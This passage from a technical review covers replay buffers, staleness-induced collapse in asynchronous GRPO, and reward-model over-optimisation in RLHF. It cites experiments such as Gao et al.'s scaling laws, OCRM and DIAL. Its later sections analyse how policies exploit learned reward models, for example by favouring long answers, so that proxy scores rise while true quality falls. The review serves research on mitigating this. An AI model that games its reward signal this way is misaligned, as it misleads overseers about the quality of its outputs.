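Strict on-policy training sets both x and y to 1. If μ is 3 and ρ is 0.1, J is then 2.8 times the variance of a fresh response. If the buffer keeps responses for ten updates, the best y is about 3.9, and J is 1.05 times the variance of the older mix. Replay therefore gives a lower J unless staleness makes the variance more than 2.7 times as large. With these values, reusing a stored response takes a quarter of the compute needed to generate a new one and train on it. The formula comes from a bound that holds for very small learning rates, so it is more useful for guiding design than for predicting accuracy.

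The main experiments trained Qwen2.5-7B on MATH, a set of competition math problems. One comparison was between a baseline with six generation workers and two trainers and a replay system with five workers and three trainers. For every unit of compute used for training, the baseline used 3 for generation and the replay system used 1.67. If the baseline was balanced, so that neither side waited for the other, μ was 3 and the replay system trained on each response 1.8 times on average.

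Arnal and colleagues report reaching the same accuracy with up to about 40% less compute, while *RL Experience Replay* describes the 40% as a saving in inference compute, meaning generation. Moving one worker from generation to training cuts generation compute per update by 44% but total compute per update by only a third. The team also found that replay made each update slightly less effective, so this split probably can't explain a 40% saving in total compute. Using four workers for generation and four for training would halve total compute per update but reuse trajectories more.

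Larger buffers slowed learning but made it more stable, and sometimes raised the model's best accuracy. Replay improved the chance of solving a problem at least once in several attempts more than the chance of solving it on a single attempt. A policy trained only on its latest outputs tends to settle on one way of solving each problem, and training on older responses seems to counteract this.

Adding a buffer without changing anything else may save nothing. If the baseline above kept six workers and two trainers but used each response 1.8 times, the trainers would become the bottleneck and the workers would produce more than the system needed. *ReFlow* (2026) also warns that replay changes the balance of work between generation and training, which makes an efficient configuration harder to find, and that replay alone does not guarantee better training overall.

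### Collapse in asynchronous training

In *GAC*, Xu, Su and colleagues (2026) studied training on responses that were always a fixed number of updates old. With Qwen3-1.7B and plain GRPO, training collapsed around step 220 when the responses were 8 updates old, step 150 at 16 updates, and step 130 at 32. Rewards and accuracy dropped abruptly and didn't recover. Training on fresh responses remained stable.

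The table gives average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks, with responses 16 updates old in every column except the first.

| Model | Fresh data, GRPO | Stale, GRPO | Stale, M2PO | Stale, BAPO | Stale, GAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 24.9% | 21.4% | 22.8% | 22.0% | 24.9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 38.9% | 32.9% | 33.6% | 34.1% | 38.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 54.4% | 47.0% | 49.7% | 49.7% | 54.0% |
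| Qwen3-8B | 53.8% | 48.0% | 49.8% | 49.3% | 53.7% |

On the largest model, the two existing methods for stale data lost 4.0 and 4.5 points, and plain GRPO lost 5.8. M2PO performed worse on stale data than Zheng and colleagues had found, as it did in the tests by Huang and colleagues.

Xu and colleagues attribute the collapse to successive gradients that keep pushing the same way and carry the policy too far. This can happen with stale responses because they don't reflect the latest updates. On fresh data, successive gradients are nearly at right angles, so the cosine of the angle between them stays near zero. At a staleness of 16, the cosine began to rise around step 80, before the collapse at step 150.

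Gradient alignment control (GAC) adjusts updates based on this cosine. It leaves the update unchanged until the cosine passes a lower threshold, then shrinks only the part of the new gradient that points along the previous one. If the threshold were 0.05 and the cosine 0.20, that part would shrink to a quarter of its size. Above a higher threshold, GAC skips the update. GAC nearly closed the gap to fresh data on all four models, which is good evidence that repeated movement in one direction contributes to the collapse.

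### How the learning rate sets the time of collapse

How far the policy moves in a given number of updates depends on the learning rate. *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* therefore varied the learning rate η together with S, the number of updates between policy refreshes on the generating workers. It used GRPO without extra corrections on two Llama models, with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters. The table gives the number of updates before collapse, which was the same for both models.

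| Updates between synchronisations (S) | η = 10⁻⁶ | η = 5 × 10⁻⁷ | η = 2 × 10⁻⁷ | η = 10⁻⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 32 | 64 | Stable | Stable |
| 16 | 32 | 64 | 160 | Stable |
| 32 | 32 | 64 | 160 | 320 |

Whether a run collapses depends on S·η, the product of the synchronisation interval and the learning rate. Every run in the table was stable when this product was 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ or less and collapsed when it was 3.2 × 10⁻⁶ or more. Doubling the interval therefore requires roughly halving the learning rate.

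The learning rate η alone determines when an unstable run collapses. In all the collapsing Llama runs, the number of updates before collapse multiplied by η was 3.2 × 10⁻⁵. The paper attributes this to the optimiser normalising the size of each step, so that a policy drifting steadily in one direction moves a distance proportional to η with each update and fails after a certain total distance. For Qwen3-8B, tested only at S = 16, this product was twice as large.

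A lower learning rate can postpone a collapse or prevent it. At S = 32, cutting the rate from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁷ delayed the collapse from 32 updates to 320, and the run looked healthy for most of that time. At 8 × 10⁻⁸, it didn't collapse in about 1,400 updates.

The evidence for these laws is weaker than their simple form suggests. Most settings had one run each, though three runs of the 3-billion-parameter model at S = 32 gave identical collapse times. The paper dates a collapse by the first synchronised policy to fail, so at S = 32 it can record collapse times only in multiples of 32 updates, which hides small differences. The results also differ from those of Xu and colleagues, whose runs collapsed sooner when the data were older. Near the boundary, the cosine between gradients stayed low until about the time of the collapse, so a low value doesn't show that a run is safe.

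The proof behind Arnal and colleagues' replay formula also requires the product of staleness and learning rate to stay below a limit. This limit is similar to the stability boundary in these experiments, and the proof supports replay only on the stable side of it.

### Why the verdicts differ

The collapse experiments used each response once, after a delay, and trained only on the responses the workers had sent most recently, so they tested the harm of staleness without the saving from replay. A replay buffer usually mixes responses of many ages, including very recent ones.

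Fresh data seem to make a large difference. Ma and colleagues trained with a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, at which the Llama runs collapsed after 32 updates even with S = 8. They reused responses hundreds of updates old, yet report that performance held up until the end of training. Each round began with one update on fresh responses, followed by two on stored ones. They also used a different algorithm, so fresh data may not be the whole explanation. Still, the S·η boundary isn't a general limit on how old replayed responses can be.

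Yoo, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO*, tested the effect of fresh data by comparing two versions of replay. One kept all the new responses in each batch and added half as many stored ones. The other drew a batch of the same size from a mix of new and stored responses. With a 4-billion-parameter model, the mixed version averaged 23.5% on five mathematics benchmarks, below the 26.7% for GRPO without replay. At 0.6 billion parameters, the choice between versions made almost no difference to average accuracy. The comparison used one run per setting.

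This result may be compatible with that of Arnal and colleagues, who also draw from a mixed pool, because the two teams compare different things. Yoo and colleagues generated just as many new responses with replay as without, so they had no savings to offset any loss per update. Arnal and colleagues accept a small loss per update because they generate fewer responses and can make more updates. When Yoo and colleagues drew uniformly from a mixed pool, accuracy at 4 billion parameters fell by 0.8 points over three runs, which is within the variation between runs and consistent with a slight loss per update.

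Their own method uses more training compute per response to learn more from each one. At 4 billion parameters and equal training compute, it was slightly more accurate than GRPO, by 0.75 points, and saw 86% as many new prompts, which reduced generation by about 14%.

Run length also matters. Yoo and colleagues stopped at step 200, but the slowest Llama collapse came after 320 updates. Ma and colleagues compare the best score each method reached at any point, which hides any later decline. Neither choice is unusual, but a developer planning a longer run has reason to be cautious about both results.

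### What to keep in the buffer

The simplest rule is an age limit on stored responses. Yoo and colleagues tried limits from 1 to 60 training steps with a 1.7-billion-parameter model, and 10 worked best. At 60, the model averaged 15.3% and solved 26.7% of problems at least once in several attempts, compared with 15.8% and 27.6% for GRPO without replay. An age limit is also more predictable than a limit on the number of stored responses. Like Sun and colleagues, Yoo and colleagues don't store groups whose responses all get the same reward, so the number of responses entering the buffer varies during training. With a fixed-size buffer, the age of the stored responses would therefore vary too.

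Ma and colleagues let old responses fade instead. Their method, FreshPER, draws trajectories more often when they have a high priority:

priority = (|r| + a small constant) · exp(−age/τ)

Here r is the reward and τ sets how quickly the priority decays. With their default τ of 500 updates, the priority halves about every 347 updates. They justify the exponential with a bound, that n old samples have an effective sample size of at most n · exp(−KL), and an assumption that the KL divergence grows steadily with age. The table gives peak scores for ordinary training, for replay whose priorities don't decay, and for FreshPER.

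| Task | On-policy | No decay | FreshPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions with web-style search | 0.508 | 0.336 | 0.742 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME) | 0.205 | 0.168 | 0.242 |
| Box-pushing puzzle, easy | 0.493 | −0.907 | 2.304 |
| Box-pushing puzzle, hard | −0.842 | −0.847 | −0.512 |
| Crossing a frozen lake, text | 0.297 | 0.281 | 0.305 |
| Crossing a frozen lake, images | 0.270 | 0.250 | 0.630 |
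| Geometry with diagrams | 0.475 | 0.447 | 0.481 |

Without decay, replay did worse than on-policy training on every task, because it kept reusing old responses with large rewards long after they had stopped being useful. With decay, the gains were large on three tasks and small on the others. The best τ also varied by task. On the easy puzzle, raising it from 500 to 1,500 reduced the score from 2.30 to −0.90, while on the text version of the frozen lake, 1,000 worked best. Replay brought no clear benefit on a simple navigation task or on school mathematics problems that the model could already solve more than 93% of the time.

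The comparison between FreshPER and on-policy training has two weaknesses. FreshPER makes three updates for each batch of new responses while on-policy training makes one, so FreshPER uses more training compute. The experiments also didn't test plain random replay of recent responses, which might have produced much of the same gain.

Replay can also draw responses with large advantages, positive or negative, more often. When one of eight attempts succeeds, the success has an advantage seven times the size of each failure's. Yoo and colleagues draw responses in proportion to the square root of the advantage's size, so they draw the success about 2.65 times as often as each failure. Over three runs, this raised average accuracy above GRPO's by 0.6 points at both 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters and by 1.7 points at 4 billion, although the last gain is smaller than the variation between runs.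 A single 8-billion-parameter run showed no gain.

Rules based on difficulty score the whole prompt instead. They often favour prompts that the policy solves about half the time, because rewards vary most among the responses to those prompts. The next table compares these rules on a model with 1.7 billion parameters, using one run per rule, the same amount of replay, and all fresh responses.

| What the buffer favours | Average accuracy | Solved at least once |
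|---|---|---|
| No replay | 15.75% | 27.64% |
| Any stored response | 16.19% | 28.96% |
| Responses to prompts of middling difficulty | 16.04% | 29.16% |
| Responses with large advantages | 16.58% | 32.35% |

Favouring prompts of medium difficulty gave no better average accuracy than choosing at random. Fresh batches already contain many such prompts, but few successes on hard ones. *Buffer Matters* targets these rare successes differently, by re-evaluating prompts that were difficult in the past and reusing high-quality responses. *ExGRPO* (Zhan et al., 2026) ranks stored experience by its value and reports average gains over on-policy training of 3.5 points on mathematical benchmarks and 7.6 on general ones, across five models.

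### Savings that are not all due to replay

Sun and colleagues report that their method reduces training time by 23% to 62% while matching GRPO, across six combinations of model and dataset. That saving comes from replay and prompt selection together, not from replay alone. To select prompts, the policy answers a small reference set of questions, and a separate model estimates the difficulty of the rest from their similarity to that set. Training then concentrates on questions of middling difficulty, which reduces the number of steps, while replay shortens each step. If prompt selection halved the number of steps and replay shortened each step by 15%, training time would fall by 57.5%, but replay alone would have saved only 15%.

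Liang et al. (2026), in *Squeeze the Soaked Sponge*, claim a much larger saving, with 30 to 450 times less generated data. That range comes from comparing their model with 15 recent models that other teams trained with their own recipes, so it doesn't isolate the effect of replay either. They also found that off-policy training implicitly favoured shorter responses, and that the model's habit of reflecting on its own answers collapsed when the data were severely off-policy.

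*RLEP* (2025) collects trajectories from a policy that has finished training, then restarts training from the beginning and mixes the stored trajectories with fresh ones. This speeds up the second run, but it saves anything overall only if the first run was needed anyway, as it might be when a developer is comparing several training setups.

### The evidence from learned preferences

The main test of stale data with a learned reward comes from *Asynchronous RLHF* (Noukhovitch et al., 2024), which trained Pythia models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. The models generated enough responses for N updates at a time, with N ranging from 1 to 64, so a larger N meant staler data. PPO's win rate, as judged by a gold reward model, was highest at N = 1 and fell as N grew.

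A policy can often raise its win rate by moving further from its starting point, so the team also plotted win rate against KL divergence. Online DPO, which trains on pairs that the reward model has ranked, was the most robust to stale data. Its results for different values of N stayed close together near the best win rate, while those of PPO and RLOO, a simpler policy-gradient method, spread out towards worse ones. Imitating the better of two responses was also less robust than online DPO. Larger policies were more robust to stale data. Larger reward models reduced over-optimisation but did not make training more robust to stale data.

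One plausible reason for online DPO's advantage is that its loss compares the current policy with the frozen starting policy and needs no ratio to the policy that generated the pair. A fixed reward model also always ranks two old responses the same way.

Noukhovitch and colleagues then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama chatbot about 40% faster than with synchronous training, without losing quality. They saved time by generating and training at the same time, not by generating less, so this 40% is unrelated to the figure from Arnal and colleagues.

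Little later work uses preferences. *Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony* includes preference tuning among its tasks and uses an objective designed for off-policy data. It reports better speed and performance than strong baselines, with models from Pythia 410M to Qwen 2.5 7B. The recent experiments on collapse and on what to keep in a buffer used automatically checked rewards, and Yoo and colleagues say they did not test learned reward models.

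Some of the rules would need changes first. Adding 100 to all of a reward model's scores doesn't change its predicted preferences, but it would make all the priorities in FreshPER nearly equal, apart from their decay with age. Ma and colleagues also allow priorities based on the size of the advantage, which avoids this problem.

With right-or-wrong rewards, a group of equally good answers has zero advantages and never enters the buffer. A reward model, however, might score four equally good answers 0.50, 0.51, 0.52 and 0.53, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation would turn these scores into advantages of about −1.3, −0.4, +0.4 and +1.3. If the reward model wrongly gives one response in a group of eight a high score and the other seven the same lower score, the high-scoring response gets the same large advantage as a rare correct answer. A buffer that favours large advantages would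 then replay that response more often than the seven scored correctly.

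## What goes wrong when the policy moves and the reward model stays fixed?

Replay with a learned reward model has two sources of error. Stored outputs are distributed differently from those the current policy produces, which importance weights can correct. The reward model also gives wrong scores to outputs unlike its training data, and weighting the policy update can't correct those scores. The scoring error affects training on fresh samples too, and it grows as the policy moves away from the outputs that people labelled. Refitting the reward model on old labels has improved results, though probably not mainly for the reason the method's inventors give. Nobody seems to have tested directly whether replay makes the scoring error worse.

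### Sampling error and scoring error

Let r be the value people would place on an output, and r̂ the reward model's score for it. If a trainer averages the scores of stored outputs from an old policy μ, the result differs from the true average for the current policy π by

E_μ[r̂] − E_π[r] = (E_μ[r̂] − E_π[r̂]) + (E_π[r̂] − E_π[r])

The first bracket is the sampling error, and importance weights remove it on average. The second is the scoring error. It doesn't involve μ, so correcting for the difference between μ and π leaves it unchanged.

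In the earlier example, where answer A scores 1 and answer B scores 3, the weights changed the average from 1.4 to 2. Now suppose people would value A at 1 but B at only 0.5. The current policy gives each answer half the time, so its true average is 0.75. The weighted average of 2 correctly gives the reward model's average for the current policy, but it is further from 0.75 than the uncorrected 1.4. The policy update also makes B more likely, although B is the worse answer.

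Most of the replay experiments described so far tested only the sampling error, because they checked sums automatically, which leaves little scoring error. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) note in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* that policies can be optimised for much longer with verifiable rewards than with preference reward models. When they trained policies for clinical counselling and creative writing on a reward model alone, the scores it gave kept rising, but results on external benchmarks eventually fell.

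### How true quality rises and then falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first careful measurements of this pattern. Human labels would have been too expensive, so they used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the gold reward model. They labelled 100,000 pairs of outputs by marking the higher-scoring output in each pair as preferred. They trained reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these pairs, then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against those reward models.

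They optimised in two ways. One was PPO, without a KL penalty in most runs. The other was best-of-n sampling, which generates n outputs and keeps the one with the highest score. In both cases, the gold score rose at first and later fell, while the trained reward model's score went on rising. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, they fitted these formulas to the change in gold score:

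best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The constant α sets the initial gain, and β sets how quickly over-optimisation erodes it. With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.4 in reinforcement learning, the gold score has risen by 1.45 at a KL divergence of 4 nats. The gain peaks at 1.79 at about 20 nats, falls to 1.35 at 64 nats, and reaches zero at 148 nats. In general, the gain peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning and at d = α/(2β) for best-of-n.

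These formulas are empirical rather than derived from a theory. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, or about 6 nats, but it also predicted results up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats.

Larger reward models had a smaller β, so the policy could move further before quality fell. The team tried only two policy sizes. The larger policy gained less from optimisation but peaked at almost the same KL divergence. With fewer than about 2,000 labels, the reward models did little better than chance. Training a reward model for four passes over the same labels instead of one left the gold score unchanged, whereas one pass over four times as many labels improved it substantially.

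Gao and colleagues suggest two causes. One is random error. If r̂ equals true quality plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed, the share of a high score's lead over the average that reflects real quality is

Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise))

Selecting for high scores then improves quality by less than the scores suggest, but never lowers it. The fall in quality therefore needs another explanation, and they attribute it mainly to outputs outside the reward model's training distribution. For instance, if longer answers were always better among the labelled pairs, the reward model may keep rewarding length after extra length stops helping.

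As with any gold model, these measurements leave out the gap between the labels and what people actually want.

### What later work changed

The problem also occurs in methods without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4's judgments as a proxy for true quality. The formula had half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence, but a quadratic in d fitted about as well. The evidence is therefore stronger for the general rise and fall in quality than for the formula's logarithm.

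Gao and colleagues did not find a clean rule for how the curve depends on the number of labels. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. In their model, every response has an independent, normally distributed quality with standard deviation σ, and a fraction p of all responses is relevant to any given prompt. With M labels and a KL budget of K nats, the average gain over the starting policy is at most

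σ √(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

With few labels, the second term is the smaller one, and a larger KL budget no longer raises the limit on the gain. If p is 0.01, 20,000 labels support a useful KL budget of about 6 nats and a gain of at most 3.5σ. With 200,000 labels, these figures rise to 8.3 nats and 4.1σ, so the extra 180,000 labels raise the maximum gain by only 18%.

The proof assumes that a label gives no information about responses outside the labelled pairs. Real reward models generalise to new responses, so the experiments matter more than the exact bound. Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model to label between 600 and 300,000 pairs, trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and measured the peak gold score. For the smallest model with noiseless labels, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak score, log M explained 99.0%, and √M explained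 80.3%. The peak score clearly grows very slowly with the number of labelled pairs, but these fits barely distinguish √(log M) from log M.

The experiments used best-of-n and a reweighting of samples from the starting policy, not policy training. Reinforcement learning produces far more KL divergence than best-of-n. Choosing the best of 16 outputs gives only about 1.8 nats, whereas PPO runs can reach tens of nats, so the results don't justify using 6 or 8 nats as the stopping point for PPO. If the number of labels limits the useful amount of optimisation, replay can help a policy reach that limit with fewer generated samples, but it can't raise the limit.

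The same problem is more visible in image generators. *Explore or Converge?* (2026) describes reduced variety, repeated structures and exaggerated local patterns after reward optimisation. *PAST* (2026) also describes distorted shapes and lost detail, and calls the problem unresolved.

### Refitting the reward model on old labels

New labels on the current policy's outputs would address the scoring error directly, but they are expensive and slow to collect. In *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) try to reduce the error using the existing labels. Their method, OCRM, applies importance weights to the reward model's training instead of the policy's.

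Their argument is that ordinary reward modelling can go wrong even with unlimited labels. Let θ° be the reward-model parameters that best fit pairs written by the first policy, and let θ* be those that best fit pairs written by the current policy. If Lᵢ is the average loss on the current policy's pairs, then

Lᵢ(θ°) ≥ Lᵢ(θ*)

This follows from the definition of θ*. The two sides generally differ when the reward model is misspecified, meaning that no setting of its parameters reproduces people's preferences exactly. The best fit is then an approximation that depends on the policy, and more labels from the first policy only give a more precise estimate of the best fit for that policy. If the reward model could represent people's preferences exactly, the same parameters would be best for both policies.

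Suppose the ideal summary has 50 words, and the value of a summary with L words is −(L − 50)²/100. The reward model can only learn to give a fixed number of points per word. The first policy mostly writes summaries of 30 and 40 words, which are worth −4 and −1, so people choose the longer one 95% of the time. If 99% of its pairs compare 30 words with 40 and 1% compare 60 with 70, the best fit is about +0.28 points per word. The policy then learns to write longer summaries, until 99% of its pairs compare 60 words with 70. People now choose the shorter summary 95% of the time, but the reward model still scores the longer one higher, no matter how many labels it had from the first policy.

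The old labels do contain the necessary information, in the 1% of pairs with long summaries. OCRM multiplies each pair's loss by

w = [π(chosen) · π(rejected)] / [π₁(chosen) · π₁(rejected)]

Here π₁ is the first policy and π is the current one. In the example, the long pairs get a weight of 99 and the short pairs get 1/99. Refitting with these weights changes the slope to about −0.28 points per word, and the policy starts writing shorter summaries again.

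The example has plenty of long pairs. If the first policy had almost never written any, a few labels would determine the result. Ackermann and colleagues prove a bound on the refitted model's excess loss that grows in proportion to the largest weight. If that weight is ten times larger, keeping the bound constant takes roughly 100 times as many labels.

In principle, the reward model needs refitting after every policy update, but one group of researchers refitted it after every 100,000 generated samples. At each refit, they also reset PPO's value network, which predicts the expected score, and measured the KL penalty from the latest policy instead of the first one.

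A larger reward model provided 278,496 labels on summaries of Reddit posts and judged the final policies. With Pythia 1B, PPO's summaries beat the reference summaries 62.9% of the time, compared with 73.6% for OCRM in three stages. These are averages over three random seeds, with standard deviations of 2.7 and 1.7 points. The other results come from single runs:

| Task and starting model | PPO or GRPO | OCRM, three stages |
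|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 80.5% | 89.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 47.3% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 64.9% | 79.8% |
| Short chat answers, Pythia 1B | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| Short chat answers, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 66.1% | 69.5% |

The gain also appeared when GPT-4.1 nano provided the labels and judged the results, with win rates of 57.0% for PPO and 70.4% for OCRM. OCRM used no new labels and, on summaries, generated the same number of samples as PPO (300,000). The refits lengthened the Pythia 1B run by 19%, from 549 to 653 minutes. If the result holds up with human labels, the gain is well worth the extra time.

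### Did the importance weights cause the gain?

The raw weights would be unusable for text because each is the product of the probability ratios of every token in two responses. Ackermann and colleagues therefore raise them to the power 0.001. If a pair of responses has become e^100 times more likely under the current policy, its weight becomes e^0.1, or about 1.1.

The main experiments limited the weights even more by dividing the current policy's probability by a mixture of 90% of the old policy's probability and 10% of the current one's. The ratio therefore can't exceed 10 before flattening or 1.002 afterwards. A pair that has become e¹⁰⁰ times less likely still gets a weight of about 0.90, so a pair the current policy strongly favours counts only about 11% more in the reward model's training than one it has almost stopped producing. In the summary-length example, that difference would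 hardly change the slope.

Ackermann and colleagues also ran Pythia 1B with parts of the method removed, using one seed:

| Version | Win rate |
|---|---|
| PPO | 59.6% |
| PPO with the value network and optimiser reset | 60.0% |
| PPO with the KL reference moved | 67.5% |
| OCRM, two stages | 68.6% |
| OCRM, three stages | 71.7% |

Moving the KL reference while keeping the original reward model accounts for 7.9 of the 9.0 points gained by two-stage OCRM. The remaining 1.1 points are less than the variation between seeds in the main experiment. Three-stage OCRM has a larger lead of 4.2 points, but that also comes from a single run.

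Another set of single runs varied the power applied to the weights, using a slightly different Pythia model, two stages and no mixture:

| Power | Weight of a pair e¹⁰⁰ times more likely | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1.1 | 74.3% |
| 0.003 | 1.3 | 70.0% |
| 0.01 | 2.7 | 74.3% |
| 0.03 | 20 | 72.2% |
| PPO, no refit | – | 64.4% |

Every setting beat PPO, but stronger weighting didn't consistently help or hurt. If correcting the distribution were the main cause of the improvement, a change from 1.1 to 20 should probably have had a clearer effect. Refitting more often made the results worse, although under that explanation it should have helped by keeping the reward model closer to the current policy. Ackermann and colleagues attribute the worse results to the value network needing time to recover after each reset.

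Refitting the reward model could help even without weighting, because a new model may make somewhat different mistakes, and a policy that had begun to exploit the old model's mistakes would lose some of the benefit. Refitting with every weight set to 1 would separate this effect from that of the weighting, but Ackermann and colleagues report no such run.

The weights do work in a small demonstration where an action is just two numbers and the reward network has only four hidden units. The team used the weights without flattening, and refitting restored the reward model's accuracy near the current policy. Three stages brought the policy close to the best possible one. The theory holds in cases like this, where the reward model is plainly too simple and the weights are manageable. A language-model reward model is much more flexible, so its errors on new outputs may come mainly from having seen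 few similar examples, and reweighting old labels adds no new ones.

The summarisation results are therefore stronger evidence for restarting the KL penalty from a recent policy than for importance-weighted reward modelling. Weakening the original penalty also improved PPO, but not enough to match OCRM.

### Adapting the reward model without labels

*Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (Wu and Choudhury, 2025) uses the current policy's unlabelled outputs to train the reward model. Its method, DIAL, adds a second output to the reward model, called a critic, which learns to distinguish labelled responses from unlabelled ones using the network's internal representation of each. The network learns to make the two sets indistinguishable to the critic while still predicting the old labels correctly. If it succeeds, what it learned about good and bad responses in the labelled set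 should carry over to the unlabelled one.

The supporting theorem bounds the reward model's error on the new outputs by its error on the old ones plus a multiple of the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions. This distance is roughly the least total movement needed to turn one distribution into the other. Unlike an importance weight, this distance remains usable when the old and new outputs barely overlap.

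Wu and Choudhury tested this during PPO on potentially harmful prompts, some of which the model should answer and some of which it should refuse. After each pass of policy training, they sampled new responses and adapted the reward model to them. Over three seeds, the policy improved faster than with a fixed reward model and did better on held-out prompts. The method needs no new labels and could use samples that PPO already generates. However, the adversarial training adds computation and can be unstable.

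DIAL also did well on other kinds of shift. With ten labelled examples from a safety dataset and 130,000 unlabelled ones, it raised average accuracy from 84.5% to 92.0%. But over-optimisation is harder to handle than a change of topic or language. If the policy has learned a new way to get high scores for bad outputs, making the reward model's internal representations of new and old outputs similar could hide the feature that should lower the new outputs' scores. Matching the two sets also becomes a questionable goal as the policy improves, since a larger share of its outputs should score well.

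Wu and Choudhury acknowledge a related danger, that the network may match the wrong things. In their example, a model that learned to pick the vegetable out of a group of fruit could transfer the rule "not fruit" to groups of vegetables by treating the vegetables as fruit. The PPO test had a clear right answer for each prompt, so it doesn't show whether DIAL works for the vaguer qualities that reward models usually score.

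### Does replay speed up over-optimisation?

There are plausible arguments on both sides, and for now they are reasoning, not established results.

Keeping only the highest-scoring outputs can favor those the reward model overrates. Suppose a policy writes 16 equally good outputs for a prompt, and the reward model's errors on them are independent and normally distributed around zero. The highest-scoring output will, on average, be overrated by about 1.8 standard deviations of the error. If a replay buffer keeps only this output, the policy trains repeatedly on an output that is no better than the others. Rescoring it with the same reward model doesn't correct the error.

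Training on fresh outputs also favours overrated ones, but it usually uses each only once. The next batch has different errors, and independent errors partly cancel out. Reusing an output four times repeats its error four times. The problem could get worse if a new output replaces a stored one only when it scores higher, as in OP-GRPO, although that method lets old scores decay. Without decay, ten rounds of eight equally good outputs would leave a stored output overrated by about 2.4 standard deviations of the scoring error.

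Selection is less harmful in practice because real outputs differ in quality. By the formula for random error, if quality and error have the same standard deviation, half of the top-scoring output's lead over the average reflects better quality. The best of 16 is then about 1.25 standard deviations better than average and overrated by the same amount. As training makes the outputs for a prompt more alike, quality accounts for less of the lead. If the standard deviation of quality is a third of that of the error, quality accounts for only 10% of the lead. A buffer of high-scoring outputs is therefore likely to be more useful early in training than late.

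Independent errors in the reward model would mostly waste updates. Quality would fall only if the errors shared a pattern, such as scoring long answers too highly. A buffer that keeps the highest-scoring answers would then fill up with long ones, and replaying them would strengthen the policy's tendency to produce long answers.

The opposing argument is that training on old data makes the policy less likely to exploit the reward model's errors. Outputs from earlier policies are more like the ones people labelled, so the reward model probably scores them more accurately. They also contain fewer examples of any exploit the policy has only recently learned. Mixing them with fresh outputs might slow the spread of that exploit, especially if the old outputs are drawn from the buffer at random instead of by score.

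*Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony* comes closest to testing this, in a summarisation experiment that trained a 410-million-parameter Pythia policy on a learned reward model and judged it with a larger gold model. A buffer keeps outputs from throughout training. For each prompt, the trainer either uses recent outputs or selects from the whole buffer by a rule based on scores. The gold win rate was 67% when the trainer used recent outputs 40% of the time, 82% at 50% and 80% at 60%.

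Over-optimisation from replaying high-scoring outputs could explain the drop to 67%, but so could stale data being harder to learn from. Changing the share of recent outputs changes both the age of the data and how often scores determine the selection. The results also don't show whether the training reward rose while the gold win rate fell, which would be the sign of over-optimisation.

In its main comparison, the method reached a win rate of 86%, the same as PPO, and stayed about as close to the starting policy. So replay with a learned reward model doesn't inevitably cause more over-optimisation. The training objective may be part of the reason. For each response it minimises

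(log Z + log π(y) − log π₀(y) − r̂(y)/β)²

where Z is a normalising constant estimated from the batch. This gives every response a target probability, and once the policy reaches it, further replay of that response has no effect. An overrated response still gets too high a target: at β = 0.05, an error of 0.1 in its score makes the target about 7.4 times too high. But repetition doesn't push it beyond that target. The policy gradient has no such target for individual responses, although PPO's clip limits each round of updates, so the result may not carry over to PPO or GRPO.

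Some evidence counts against the argument that old data limit how far the policy moves. In the asynchronous summarisation experiments described earlier, PPO had a worse trade-off between win rate and KL divergence when it trained on staler data. Old outputs may come from a region that the reward model scores accurately, but training on them doesn't necessarily keep the policy there.

A developer who wants a buffer of high-scoring outputs could reduce the selection effect by using one reward model to train the policy and another to decide which outputs to keep. If their errors were independent, the second model would be no more likely to overrate an output that the first had overrated than any other. This requires extra scoring, which takes little compute for scalar models, but it wouldn't help with mistakes that both models share.

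### KL limits, ensembles and early stopping

Without a KL penalty, the policy can drift far from where it started and produce much worse responses. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), removing the penalty from PPO increased the final policy's distance from the starting policy from 9.2 to 192.6 nats and reduced its win rate against human-written responses from 40.2% to 7.2%.

However, a penalty may do no more than stop the policy earlier. When Gao and colleagues varied its strength, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved, so stopping an unpenalised run at the same distance would have worked equally well. Lambert writes that a stronger penalty reduces over-optimisation at a given KL distance but requires more training steps. Gao and colleagues warn that their result may be sensitive to training settings, so the disagreement remains unresolved.

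Distance alone also doesn't reliably predict harm. The pessimistic reward model in the same 2025 paper, which the team trained to avoid overestimating unfamiliar responses, allowed a policy to perform well at a large KL divergence without any penalty. The gain from moving OCRM's reference suggests that a penalty permanently tied to the starting policy can hold back useful learning.

Replay makes the KL penalty harder to estimate, because the samples don't come from the current policy. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) compared four ways of including the penalty and found that all give biased gradients on off-policy data. In a test on mathematics problems with asynchronous training, training was stable with two of them, but unstable with the other two and with no penalty. Because the rewards were verifiable, the test didn't measure over-optimisation of a learned reward model.

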